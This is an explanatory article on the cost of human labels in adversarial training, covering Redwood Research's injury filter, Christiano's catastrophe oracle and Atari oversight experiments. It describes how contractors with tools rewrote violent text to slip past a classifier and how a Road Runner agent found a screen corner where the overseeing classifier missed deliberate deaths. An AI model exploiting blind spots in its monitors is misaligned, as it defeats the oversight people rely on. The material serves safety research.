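# Training AI models on failures that only people can judge: the cost of human labels and how to need fewer

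## Why can some failures be judged only by people?

Adversarial training is a method of making an AI model safer by repeatedly searching for cases where it fails and training it on them. A failure here is an output or action that the people responsible for the model would judge unacceptable under a written definition. Developers therefore need a judgment on every case the search produces. A program can judge some cases, but a person has to read and judge the rest. A person's judgment of one case is called a human label. When failures are rare, people read many harmless cases for each failure they find, which makes the labels expensive.

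A computer can check in seconds whether a model's code passes a test suite, which is a set of inputs with known correct results. But if a model has to add a sentence to a story without injuring anyone in it, a person has to read the story to judge whether the model succeeded.

An automatic checker is a program that correctly decides, without a person, whether a case is a failure. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but anyone who has test cases with ample coverage can check a solution quickly. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Among other things, he wants a check to take seconds and to run on many answers at once, neither of which a human reader can do.

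The purest automatic checkers work on mathematical proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Several independent programs then checked the proof, which ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts still had to vet the formal statement to make sure that the programs were checking the right theorem, but they only had to do this once. An automatic checker requires human judgement for the specification, and every verdict after that takes only computing time, whereas without such a checker people have to judge every case.

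Test suites check code much less reliably than Lean checks proofs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks, grades a model's code by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of the software projects concerned review AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches were just untidy, while others broke other code or didn't fix the fault. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that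 about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken, some because incomplete fixes could pass. So tests can judge code automatically only to the extent that they capture what people want from it.

### What a keyword list misses

Stories have no answer key, which *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to write fiction, treats as the main obstacle to rewarding them. The injury task comes from a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe training a filter for machine-written fan fiction. Their definition of a failure is fairly exact. A sentence fails if, on the most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury must be at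 least as bad as a bruise or a cut and must have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death count as injuries.

A filter that searches for words such as "blood", "stab" and "hurt" would misapply this definition. In one of the project's stories, the narrator insists on being fine, a companion says to look at your hand, and the narrator asks what about it. The next sentence is "It's your only one!" The narrator has lost a hand, but the sentence contains no word that anyone would put on the list. In another story, a boy has already cut himself by accident, and the next sentence is "He stated that it didn't hurt, so they continued to practice." This sentence contains "hurt" but describes no new injury. Filters that the project had trained also misclassified both sentences, so the difficulty goes beyond word-matching.

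More detailed rules help a little. Ziegler and colleagues found that "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if a weapon word such as "sword" appeared nearby and no food word such as "bread" did. They used rules like this to collect stories in which injuries were likely, which people then labeled. The rules couldn't replace the labels, because the definition of injury depends on how a passage naturally reads and on what the new sentence adds to the ones before it.

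In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led the project, explained why it studied a task with no automatic checker. Some real tasks have no formal specification, he said, and research has to face them at some point. He also worried that researchers with an automatic checker would be tempted to use it far more often than they could ever ask people, and would then develop methods that are no use where people have to judge.

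### Where the training loop needs a verdict

Applied to the injury filter, adversarial training runs as follows.

1. Find a candidate, meaning a story whose last sentence the filter scores as harmless although it may not be.
2. Get a verdict. A person reads the story and applies the definition.
3. If the sentence does injure someone, add the story to the training data as a failure example.
4. Retrain the filter on the enlarged data.
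5. Search again, this time against the retrained filter.

Step 2 needs a human label for every candidate, including those that turn out to be harmless. Developers need people again after training. To choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a sentence, developers must know what each possible setting lets through and what it blocks. They must then measure the result on new cases with new labels, because a filter's performance on its training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

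Ziegler objected to automating step 2 with a second model. An automatic attack changes words in a violent sentence until the filter's score drops, but the changes may also remove the violence, so someone must check that the sentence still describes an injury. If another model could reliably do that checking, Ziegler said, the developers should have used that model as the filter. Filan replied that a model that searches for the filter's weak spots still adds new information, because people label whatever it finds. Ziegler agreed that his team had perhaps overstated the point, but he still held that a model that starts with roughly the same knowledge as the filter, and gets no extra data, shouldn't be able to produce the filter's failures reliably. Even this narrower claim doesn't cover a stronger model, which might judge well but be too slow or expensive to run on every output in use.

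### Christiano's oracle

An older, more abstract version of the loop makes it easier to see where the expense comes from. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described it in *Learning with catastrophes*, a 2016 blog post that he republished in 2019. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

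In the model, an agent acts in an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, which records what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show any transcript to an oracle, which answers whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality-assurance analyst. The transcripts can be invented, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. In real use, nobody can ask the oracle, because an analyst has no time to review each action before the agent takes it. The method fails if even one transcript is catastrophic. Christiano judges a method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none happens.

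The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could reasonably expect it to handle them. Plausibility matters because the search can generate any situation, however unrealistic. Without this condition, the oracle would fault a car for hitting pedestrians who materialise under its wheels.

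Christiano also assumes that some policy exists which never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called this assumption "somewhat strong" in the comments. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for every bad outcome some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decision, and Shah took this to mean that the method guards only against catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. A commenter replied that the two conditions already covered this. Shah answered that the post should still have flagged it as something the oracle must be able to do. People who write instructions for labellers face the same question, because they have to specify what the system is responsible for.

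With unlimited questions to the oracle, a simple procedure hardens the agent before each episode:

1. Run A in every possible environment and have the oracle judge each transcript.
2. If one is catastrophic, put it into A's training data with a reward of −1 and start again.

The procedure eventually stops, when a full search finds nothing. Each pass through step 2 gives A another example of what to avoid, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of examples to find the best policy that avoids catastrophes. Christiano's upper bound on the number of passes is the number of examples needed (the learning time) plus the number of episodes.

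Step 1 requires an exponential search, which Christiano names as the big problem with the procedure. If an environment can show the agent either of two things at each of 100 moments, it can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, about 10³⁰, and each extra moment doubles the number. If the oracle is a person, the amount of reading is also a problem. The bound covers only the catastrophic transcripts, but the person has to judge every transcript, and nearly all of them contain nothing bad.

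Christiano's more practical version replaces the full search with an adversary, B, which plays the part of the environment. B earns +1 when a game ends in catastrophe and −1 when it doesn't, so it learns where A is weak. The real episode starts only after A has played N games in a row without a catastrophe. The hope is that if B can't cause one, the real world can't either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and didn't think it could work on its own. It also still needs many verdicts, because the oracle has to judge every game. Even a flawless agent needs at least N verdicts before each episode.

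All of this supposes that the oracle answers correctly, so human labels are a sound basis for training only when people can recognize the failures. Christiano thought a person could serve as the oracle for weak AI systems, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a human judge. For powerful systems, he proposed a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. The team would also need a solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how to learn enough about why a system acted to judge the action properly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay, makes the same distinction. If a person can tell from a transcript whether something is wrong, developers can find a fault, fix it and check again. They can't rely on this with a system smarter than its overseers, because the problems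 may be too subtle for a person to catch.

### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A filter's false negatives are failures that it passes as acceptable, and its false positives are acceptable cases that it marks as failures. Ziegler and colleagues tested their final filter on 100,033 machine-written continuations, which they had not selected for injuries. The counts for harmless sentences follow from their reported false positive rate of 24.5%.

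| | Filter blocked it | Filter passed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People labelled it an injury | 2,445 | 2 (false negatives) | 2,447 |
| People labelled it harmless | about 23,900 (false positives) | about 73,700 | 97,586 |

The failure rate (the share of failures among cases drawn as they occur in use) is 2.4% here before any filtering, or 2,447 out of 100,033. The filter missed fewer than one injury in a thousand, but only by also blocking about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Roughly nine in ten of the sentences it blocked were harmless.

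The threshold determines this trade-off. The filter gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and Ziegler and colleagues had it block anything above 0.0018. A higher threshold would have blocked fewer harmless sentences but let more injuries through. A threshold of zero would have been safe but useless, because the filter would block practically everything. People had to judge quality as well as injury, because the researchers chose the threshold by having people compare pairs of continuations and say which was better written. They then took the lowest threshold at which readers liked the filtered text about as well as the unfiltered text. If readers preferred the filtered text 50% of the time, that would mean no loss of quality, and the researchers required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%.

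The threshold could be set this low without much loss of quality because a story can continue in many ways, so if the filter blocks one sentence, the generator can write another. Ziegler expected a cautious filter to reduce quality more on a task with few good answers.

### Models that stand in for the reader

A commenter on Christiano's post, avturchin, suggested getting around the rule that nobody can ask the oracle in real use by training a separate network to predict the oracle's answers and consulting that network instead. A model that is trained or prompted to stand in for human verdicts in this way is a learned estimator. It makes both of the errors in the table, and developers can find out how often only by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

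Learned estimators come in three kinds. A failure predictor estimates the probability of failure from the input alone, before the system runs. Given the opening of a story, for example, it would estimate the chance that someone is injured in the next sentence. A failure classifier learns from human labels and scores a finished output or a proposed action, as the injury filter does. An LLM judge is a language model that labels outputs according to written instructions. Its label is often just yes or no, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) criticises as a noisy signal when a response meets only some of the requirements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to review test problems that an AI agent had written. Models' scores on the problems weren't enough, because a broken problem produces the same low score as a hard one.

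## How many human labels are needed, and what do they cost?

The cost of labelling depends mostly on how many harmless cases people read before they find a failure. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Trial without Error* after spending hours watching software learn to play Atari video games. The software, a reinforcement learning agent, learned by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. The researchers wanted one that never made certain mistakes, even at the start of training, so they put a person between the agent and the game.

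At each step, the person saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action would have caused a failure, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Each step produced one human label, whether or not the person stepped in. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a failure classifier on these labels and used it to do the blocking from then on.

### Time per label, cases per failure, failures needed

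The person's total time is the time per label multiplied by the number of cases. The number of cases depends on two other things. A classifier needs a certain number of failures to learn from, and the person has to sit through harmless cases until that many failures have turned up. So the formula becomes:

human time = time per label × cases read per failure found × failures needed

If people see cases as they occur in use, the middle factor is one divided by the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, they read 100 cases per failure on average.

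In Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted it as a failure if the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. This does no harm in ordinary Pong, but they wanted a simple test. The person labelling the frames needed 0.8 seconds for each one, saw one failure in every 166 frames, and had labelled 120 failures by the end. That comes to about 4.4 hours of labelling (0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds).

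Two of these numbers were unusually favorable. 120 failures were enough to train the classifier because the height of a paddle is a very simple concept, and failures were common because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden strip. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had mostly learned to stay out and attempted a failure only about once in 100,000 frames. Starting with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 failures would have taken about 110 days of watching round the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts (0.8 seconds per frame × 100,000 frames per failure × 120 failures).

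The definition of failure is the same in both calculations, and so is the speed of the person. The only difference is that the second agent is safer, which makes each failure about 600 times as expensive to find. Adversarial training runs into the same problem whenever it works. People found an injury in about one of every 41 unfiltered continuations, but in only about one of every 37,000 that the finished injury filter passed. (The second figure rests on just two injuries, so the true one could easily be half or double that.)

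Failures can also be hard to find because the agent takes a long time to reach the places where they happen. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

People need at least about 0.1 seconds to judge a frame, so working faster could cut the 110 days of labeling only to 14. The number of failures needed also has a minimum, because a classifier that must miss almost no failures needs a substantial number of examples of both failures and safe cases. The remaining factor is the number of labels per failure. In most settings nearly all labels go to safe cases, and the researchers expected that a larger share of failures would cut the total labeling time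 without making the classifier worse.

### What the 4.5 hours bought

Saunders and colleagues tried the scheme on three games, with two of them as the overseers. They slowed the games down during the human phase, then trained the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours under the classifier.

| Game | What counted as a failure | Failures under the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
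| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand failures in each game, so the two zeros are evidence that oversight worked. The overseen agents still learned to play well. But the researchers picked failures that a person can prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent a lost point, an overseer would need to understand the game much better.

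The researchers also tested whether the agent still needed a classifier once it had learned what to avoid. The agent still received a large penalty for each failure, but nothing blocked its actions. Its failure rate fell to a low level and stayed there. In Pong, the remaining failures came from forgetting. An agent that rarely enters the forbidden strip is rarely reminded of the penalty, and its probability of taking a forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action, it stopped attempting forbidden actions.

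The classifier has to stay on for as long as the agent keeps learning, but people don't necessarily have to label again for each new agent. In Pong, where the definition of failure was simple, one set of labels was enough. The classifier blocked every failure by agents with other designs and settings, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip.

### The top right corner

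The results were worse in Road Runner, a game in which the player is a bird that runs from a coyote and scores points by eating seed. Agents often learn to die on purpose at a precise moment, because dying then lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the unfamiliar Level 2. The classifier should have stopped this, since any death on Level 1 counted as a failure.

An early version of the classifier stopped it for a long time. After 16 million frames, though, the death rate climbed almost to the level seen with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that this position looked too different from the others for the classifier to recognise the danger. The agent tried things at random and repeated whatever earned points, which amounts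 to a search for cases that the classifier gets wrong, even though the agent had no information about the classifier.

To repair the classifier, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had trained it on, then trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 20. Twenty minutes is about 7% of the original 4.5 hours, and it seems unlikely that spending them on new labels would have helped as much. The formula doesn't account for wrong labels. If some are wrong, developers may do better to check labels than to collect more, for instance by having several people label the same case, even though this raises the time per label.

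### Why the scheme would not scale

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to more complex environments because it would take too much human time. They suggested several remedies, most of which reduce one of the factors in the formula.

Classifiers that learn from less data would need fewer failures. Classifiers that learn from explanations as well as verdicts might also need fewer, although a person takes longer to explain why an action is catastrophic than to block it. To reduce the number of cases per failure, developers could build agents that seek out failures early in training, or pre-train an agent in a simulation to do so. They could also use active learning and call the person only when the agent approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar. But the program that decides when to call must have no false negatives, because nobody is watching when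 it doesn't call.

An agent that learns faster gets through the whole game sooner, so the person sees every type of failure sooner. But it also learns to avoid failures sooner, and they then become rare in the labelled data, as happened in Pong.

The last remedy on the list is an agent that learns a model of its world, so it can predict a catastrophe without causing one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Look Before You Leap*. Several classifiers learn to imitate a person's blocking decisions. Before each action, the system simulates what would follow, and if the simulation contains a catastrophe, it blocks the action and plans a safe one. It can therefore also prevent failures caused many steps earlier, which the 2017 experiment had left out. On several safety tasks, it needed less experience and had fewer catastrophes than the comparison methods.

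*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in the physical world, reports that systems that learn from human interventions generally still rely on the operator to monitor the machine, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its own system gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the human operator as a backup.

### Showing that failures are rare

Developers also need labels to measure how safe the finished model is. Suppose people label n cases drawn at random from real use and find no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, so developers need to estimate how high it could be.

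If the failure rate is p, a single case is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which drops to 5% when np is about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce no failures in n cases less than 5% of the time. When a sample of n cases has no failures, statisticians say that the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

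Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and gives it for samples of more than 30 patients. Turned around, it tells developers how many labels they need before they can claim a given failure rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Labels needed, with no failure among them | Time at 0.8 seconds per label |
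| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 40 minutes |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 67 hours |

These numbers apply when people find no failures. If they find one among the n cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and the developers need over 50% more labels to make the same claim. The rule also assumes that people recognise every failure they read. If they miss half of them, finding no failures in 3,000 cases shows only that the rate is below about 0.2%.

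Repeated testing weakens the claim further. Suppose developers follow Christiano's rule of N clean games before real use, with N = 3,000, and the agent fails in 0.1% of games. It still has a 5% chance of a clean run. If the developers retrain and test it again, for ten tests in total, and none of the retraining helps, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. They would then release an agent no safer than the one they started with. To avoid this, they must require a longer run each time or limit the number of attempts.

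Developers can reuse old labels to test a retrained filter, provided that the labelled sentences never entered its training data. But if they retrain the model that writes the sentences, it will write different ones, and people have to label those from scratch.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule with Bayesian methods, which combine the new count with what people already knew, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They warn that using the upper bound to be cautious may backfire, and they favour prior estimates that contain real information. A developer with 50,000 labels on last month's model knows something about this month's, but has to judge how much of it carries over. If retraining introduced a new type of failure, the old labels would make the new model look safer than it is. Importance sampling can also save labels by drawing suspicious cases more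 often and correcting for it.

Ruling out a given failure rate costs much less than collecting a set of failure examples. It requires a sample with no failures, which takes as many labels as finding three failures at that rate. Finding 120 failures takes 40 times as many labels.

### What an hour of judgment costs

Anyone can judge a frame of Pong in less than a second. Most of the failures developers now worry about take longer to judge, and some need an expert.

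*AI Trainer Salary*, by Mercor, which recruits people for this work, puts average pay at about $31 an hour in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. Specialists earn far more. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

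AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of AI-training recruiters. On 4 December 2026 the median advertised rate for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and AI safety work was $90 an hour for jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance the median was $300 at one platform and $24 at another, so a single "price of expert labelling" doesn't mean much. These rates are what a worker might earn, and a lab also has to pay whatever the platform charges on top.

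### What one case costs

The cost of a label depends more on how long a case takes than on hourly pay. The longest cases are transcripts of AI agents, which record every message, search and command in a task that may run for hours. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of 148 agent transcripts with their errors marked, earned $12.66 per transcript for 30 to 40 minutes of work. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) adds the four rounds of checking that followed, at 20 minutes each, for a total of about 115 minutes per transcript. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $38.

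Even 115 minutes is too short to read a typical transcript in full. Those that came from questions for general assistants average about 287,000 tokens, or roughly 215,000 words, which would take 14 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The annotators must have skipped most of the text. That is sensible where a transcript is repetitive, but it means a label on a long transcript is based on only part of the text.

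For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts identified the decisive mistake in each of 184 logs from teams of AI agents. This took them 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. All 184 logs were already known to be failures, because the agents' answers could be checked against correct ones. Nobody had to read successful runs to find them, so in the formula, the experts read one case per failure.

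Ma and colleagues found that checking only how a run ended, though cheaper, misses many errors. They gave agents puzzles in which a program could check each action. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents solved anyway. A correct final answer doesn't show whether the agent did something wrong along the way, such as deleting a file it had no permission to touch.

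Finished professional work takes even longer to judge. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals judged documents, spreadsheets and other work that AI models had produced for tasks from 44 occupations. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86, based on median wages. The researchers note that people as experienced as theirs probably cost more. The same review would cost $164 at the $90 an hour advertised for safety work, and $727 at an attorney's rate of $400 an hour.

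### The formula with current numbers

The next table uses the lower prices, $12.66 per transcript and $86 per piece of professional work, and the same 120 failures from Pong. Its figures apply if people read cases chosen at random.

| Failure rate | Finding 120 failures in transcripts | Finding 120 failures in professional work | Clean sample of transcripts | Clean sample of professional work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
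| 1% | $152,000 | $1.03 million | $3,800 | $25,800 |
| 0.1% | $1.52 million | $10.3 million | $38,000 | $258,000 |
| 0.001% | $152 million | $1.03 billion | $3.8 million | $25.8 million |

Some of these figures are probably too high, because *TRAIL*'s annotators located and classified every error, and judging only whether there was a failure should be quicker. Others are too low. Most definitions of failure are harder to learn than the height of a paddle, so 120 examples will often not be enough, and the transcript price doesn't include paying second readers.

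Almost no one could do the labeling in the bottom row. Finding 120 failures at a rate of 0.001% means reading 12 million transcripts, which would take 7 million hours at 35 minutes each. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a story from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If all of them read transcripts for eight hours a day, they would need about a month. The developers would then retrain the model and need new failures.

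At higher failure rates, a large developer can afford the labels, as a rough estimate from one real case shows. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, that had lost to a human professional's, and had experts review it again. The experts rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 had won 39% of the comparisons, so at most 61% of its work had lost, and at most about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic. People would then have to review at least 55 pieces of work to find one such failure, which takes 100 hours and costs about $4,700. Finding 120 failures would cost roughly $570,000, or $5.7 million if the model failed a tenth as often.

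### Reading with a model's help

Research teams that study agent failures already use language models to reduce this reading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps in total, and calls labelling by hand alone prohibitively expensive. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted annotations for each run, then two people independently reviewed the whole run and decided every label. *SearchAuditor* (2026) used the same model on failed web searches that averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, which would each take over three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The model proposed a few places where the error might be, and one person checked each proposal against the transcript and could correct or reject it. *Annotrace* (2026) is a tool for working this way, in which a model answers the same questions about each step that the human annotator will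 answer.

All three reduce the time per label but still require a person to check every case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the limit on such time savings in a related setting, where an expert reviews every AI draft. By *GDPval*'s figures, an expert takes 404 minutes to do the task from scratch and 109 to review a draft. Even if the drafts were instant and always good enough, the expert would finish at most 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing also got faster. A developer whose people check every case faces a similar limit, however good the model's suggestions are.

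Labelling most cases without people reduces the cost much more. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier project in which an LLM judge labelled agent transcripts for an average of $1.80 each, about a twentieth of the $38 for *TRAIL*'s five-person process. Even at that price, judging the 12 million transcripts in the bottom row would cost $21.6 million.

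## How can failures be found faster than by reading random outputs?

A person who knows the definition of a failure can write one instead of waiting for one to turn up. Redwood Research hired people to do this for its injury filter and recorded how long each failure took them.

A language model called the generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. If the filter blocked that sentence, the generator tried again, up to 100 times. Ziegler told Filan that the aim was a system that never added an injury, whatever story anyone gave it.

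The first training set contained 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. At the natural rate of 2.4%, about 4,000 would have described injuries. The word rules for picking violent stories raised the share to 10%, or about 16,600, so people read ten snippets per injury instead of 41.

More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. New labellers first had to match the staff's answers on ten snippets, and staff kept auditing some of their work. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the filter learned to treat "unsure" as an injury. To save money, Ziegler and colleagues had 89% of the training snippets labelled only once. When labels conflicted, a staff member's answer took priority, then the most common answer, then the most cautious one.

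They were stricter with the test data. Two people labelled every snippet, and a more trusted third person settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary snippets but on 10.2% of those that people had written to fool the filter. A mix-up with the labelling company removed the "unsure" option for the test data, so many borderline snippets were labelled as injuries.

### Three rounds of attack

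In the first round, contractors wrote stories from scratch on a web page that showed them the filter's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury.

For the second round, GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, rewrote these snippets with new names and details. A program threw out every version that the filter already caught, and people labelled the rest. This was quick because checking a sentence takes much less time than inventing one. But only 21% of the labelled paraphrases contained an injury, so the filter had correctly passed the other 79%.

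In the third round, people used tools to edit a violent snippet until the filter no longer caught it. The page highlighted the words that most affected the score, based on how sharply the score would respond to a small change in each word's numerical representation. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top. The person had to pick one that kept the injury in the snippet.

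One recorded attack took 23 minutes. In the starting text, which the filter scored at 0.67, a narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building. The attacker replaced binoculars with a rifle scope and rubble with overgrowth, and after many more swaps the narrator was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze". The final text scored 0.002, but it is quite hard to tell from it whether anyone has died.

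| Round | Who wrote the snippets | Added to the training data | Labelled as injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People alone | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3, by paraphrasing | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | People with tools | 4,904 | 62% |

Even among the paraphrases, finding each injury took only about five labels, and among the tool-written snippets it took fewer than two. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new filter. They kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing an ordinary snippet for each new one they added, so that any improvement would come from better examples rather than more of them. By the end, the new snippets made up about 11% of the data.

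### The thousandfold saving

When Redwood announced its results, it compared reading random outputs with having contractors write failures themselves. The baseline filter, trained before any of the attacks, let an injury through in about 0.003% of the system's outputs, so people would have to read about 30,000 random outputs to find one such failure, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tools could write one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

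A reader objected that this comparison was unfair. Contractors asked to find failures without the tools would write their own outputs rather than read random ones, and would probably succeed far more often than 0.003% of the time. The team agreed and ran the missing experiment.

| Average time to find one failure | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline filter | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
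| Filter after all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the baseline filter, the tools saved about a third of the time. At the same hourly cost, 20 minutes of work without them costs about $12, roughly 800 times less than random reading. So nearly all of the saving came from asking people to write failures. The team guessed that the tools would help more with blatant injuries, which are harder to get past the filter, but didn't measure this.

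The $8 and the $10,000 also buy different kinds of failure. Random reading finds injuries that the generator actually wrote, while the contractors could write anything, including sentences the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly because another rule would have slowed the contractors down and partly because they wanted the filter to hold up in unusual situations. Failures written by contractors can be used for training, but estimating how often the system fails in use still requires a random sample.

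### What the training changed

Adversarial training doubled the time that a contractor with tools needed to fool the filter, from 13 minutes to 26. Later filters also caught most of the snippets that people had written to fool earlier ones. The snippets that fooled the last filter worked nearly as well on earlier filters, which suggests that the training had missed that filter's remaining weak spots rather than created them.

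The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The baseline filter missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test data, and the filters after rounds one, two and three missed three, two and two respectively. There was little room for improvement because the baseline's very low threshold already stopped nearly every injury.

These counts don't directly give the failure rate of the whole system. Some stories lead to an injury almost every time, so the generator has to try many sentences, and each one is another chance for the filter to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each story by 1/p, where p is the share of its continuations that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts one sentence in 20, the story counts 20 times. These weights let them estimate the failure rate under all four filters from a single labelled set. Labelling each system's outputs separately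 would have taken four times as many labels. The estimates were 0.003% for the baseline and 0.0022% for the final filter, but with so few misses, both 95% intervals start at zero and overlap almost completely.

One reader of the announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that a person without tools couldn't find a failure. The project fell short of that standard, because an unaided contractor could still find a failure in the final filter in under an hour. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

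### Why it fell short

The team later added a notice to its announcement saying that the tone had been too positive and published its own explanations, which it called informed speculation.

Its first explanation was that the instructions pushed contractors toward the edge of the definition. They had to make the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text. In one late example, a character says someone made it look easy yesterday, and only the earlier sentences show that "it" means slitting a throat. With the same tools, a researcher took about an hour to get a much plainer sentence past the filter, beginning "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". The training data had few examples this plain, so the filter had little chance to learn from them.

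A commenter tried a similar sentence on GPT-3, which identified the injury when prompted to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the attacker had written the sentence to fool a different model. A fair test would be to attack GPT-3 itself with the same tools and measure how long it takes to fool it.

The team also thought it had retrained the filter too rarely. It did so only once while contractors were using the tools, and many contractors found a trick that worked and repeated it. Retraining after each small batch would have forced them to look for new tricks. The team also suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the odd style of tool-written text. If so, the doubled attack time overstates how much better the filter had become at recognising injuries.

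The filter was also small (304 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and it barely learned from the new examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it passed more than 99% of the tool-written snippets held back for validation, although people had labelled about two thirds of them as injuries. A larger model would probably have learned more from the same labels. Ziegler and colleagues still expected the basic problem to remain, since even the best models of 2022 got things wrong that people find obvious.

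Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had also been too broad. He would now define the failures that matter narrowly and train against a wider set of outputs around them, so that a mistake near the edge of that set does no harm. For its next experiments, the team chose simpler tasks with an automatic checker. This let it test ideas much faster, but the new tasks lacked the difficulty that made the injury task worth studying.

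### What can an attacking model aim at?

A model could write attacks far faster than a contractor. But to train the model by reinforcement learning, developers have to score many thousands of its attempts, and people can't judge them all.

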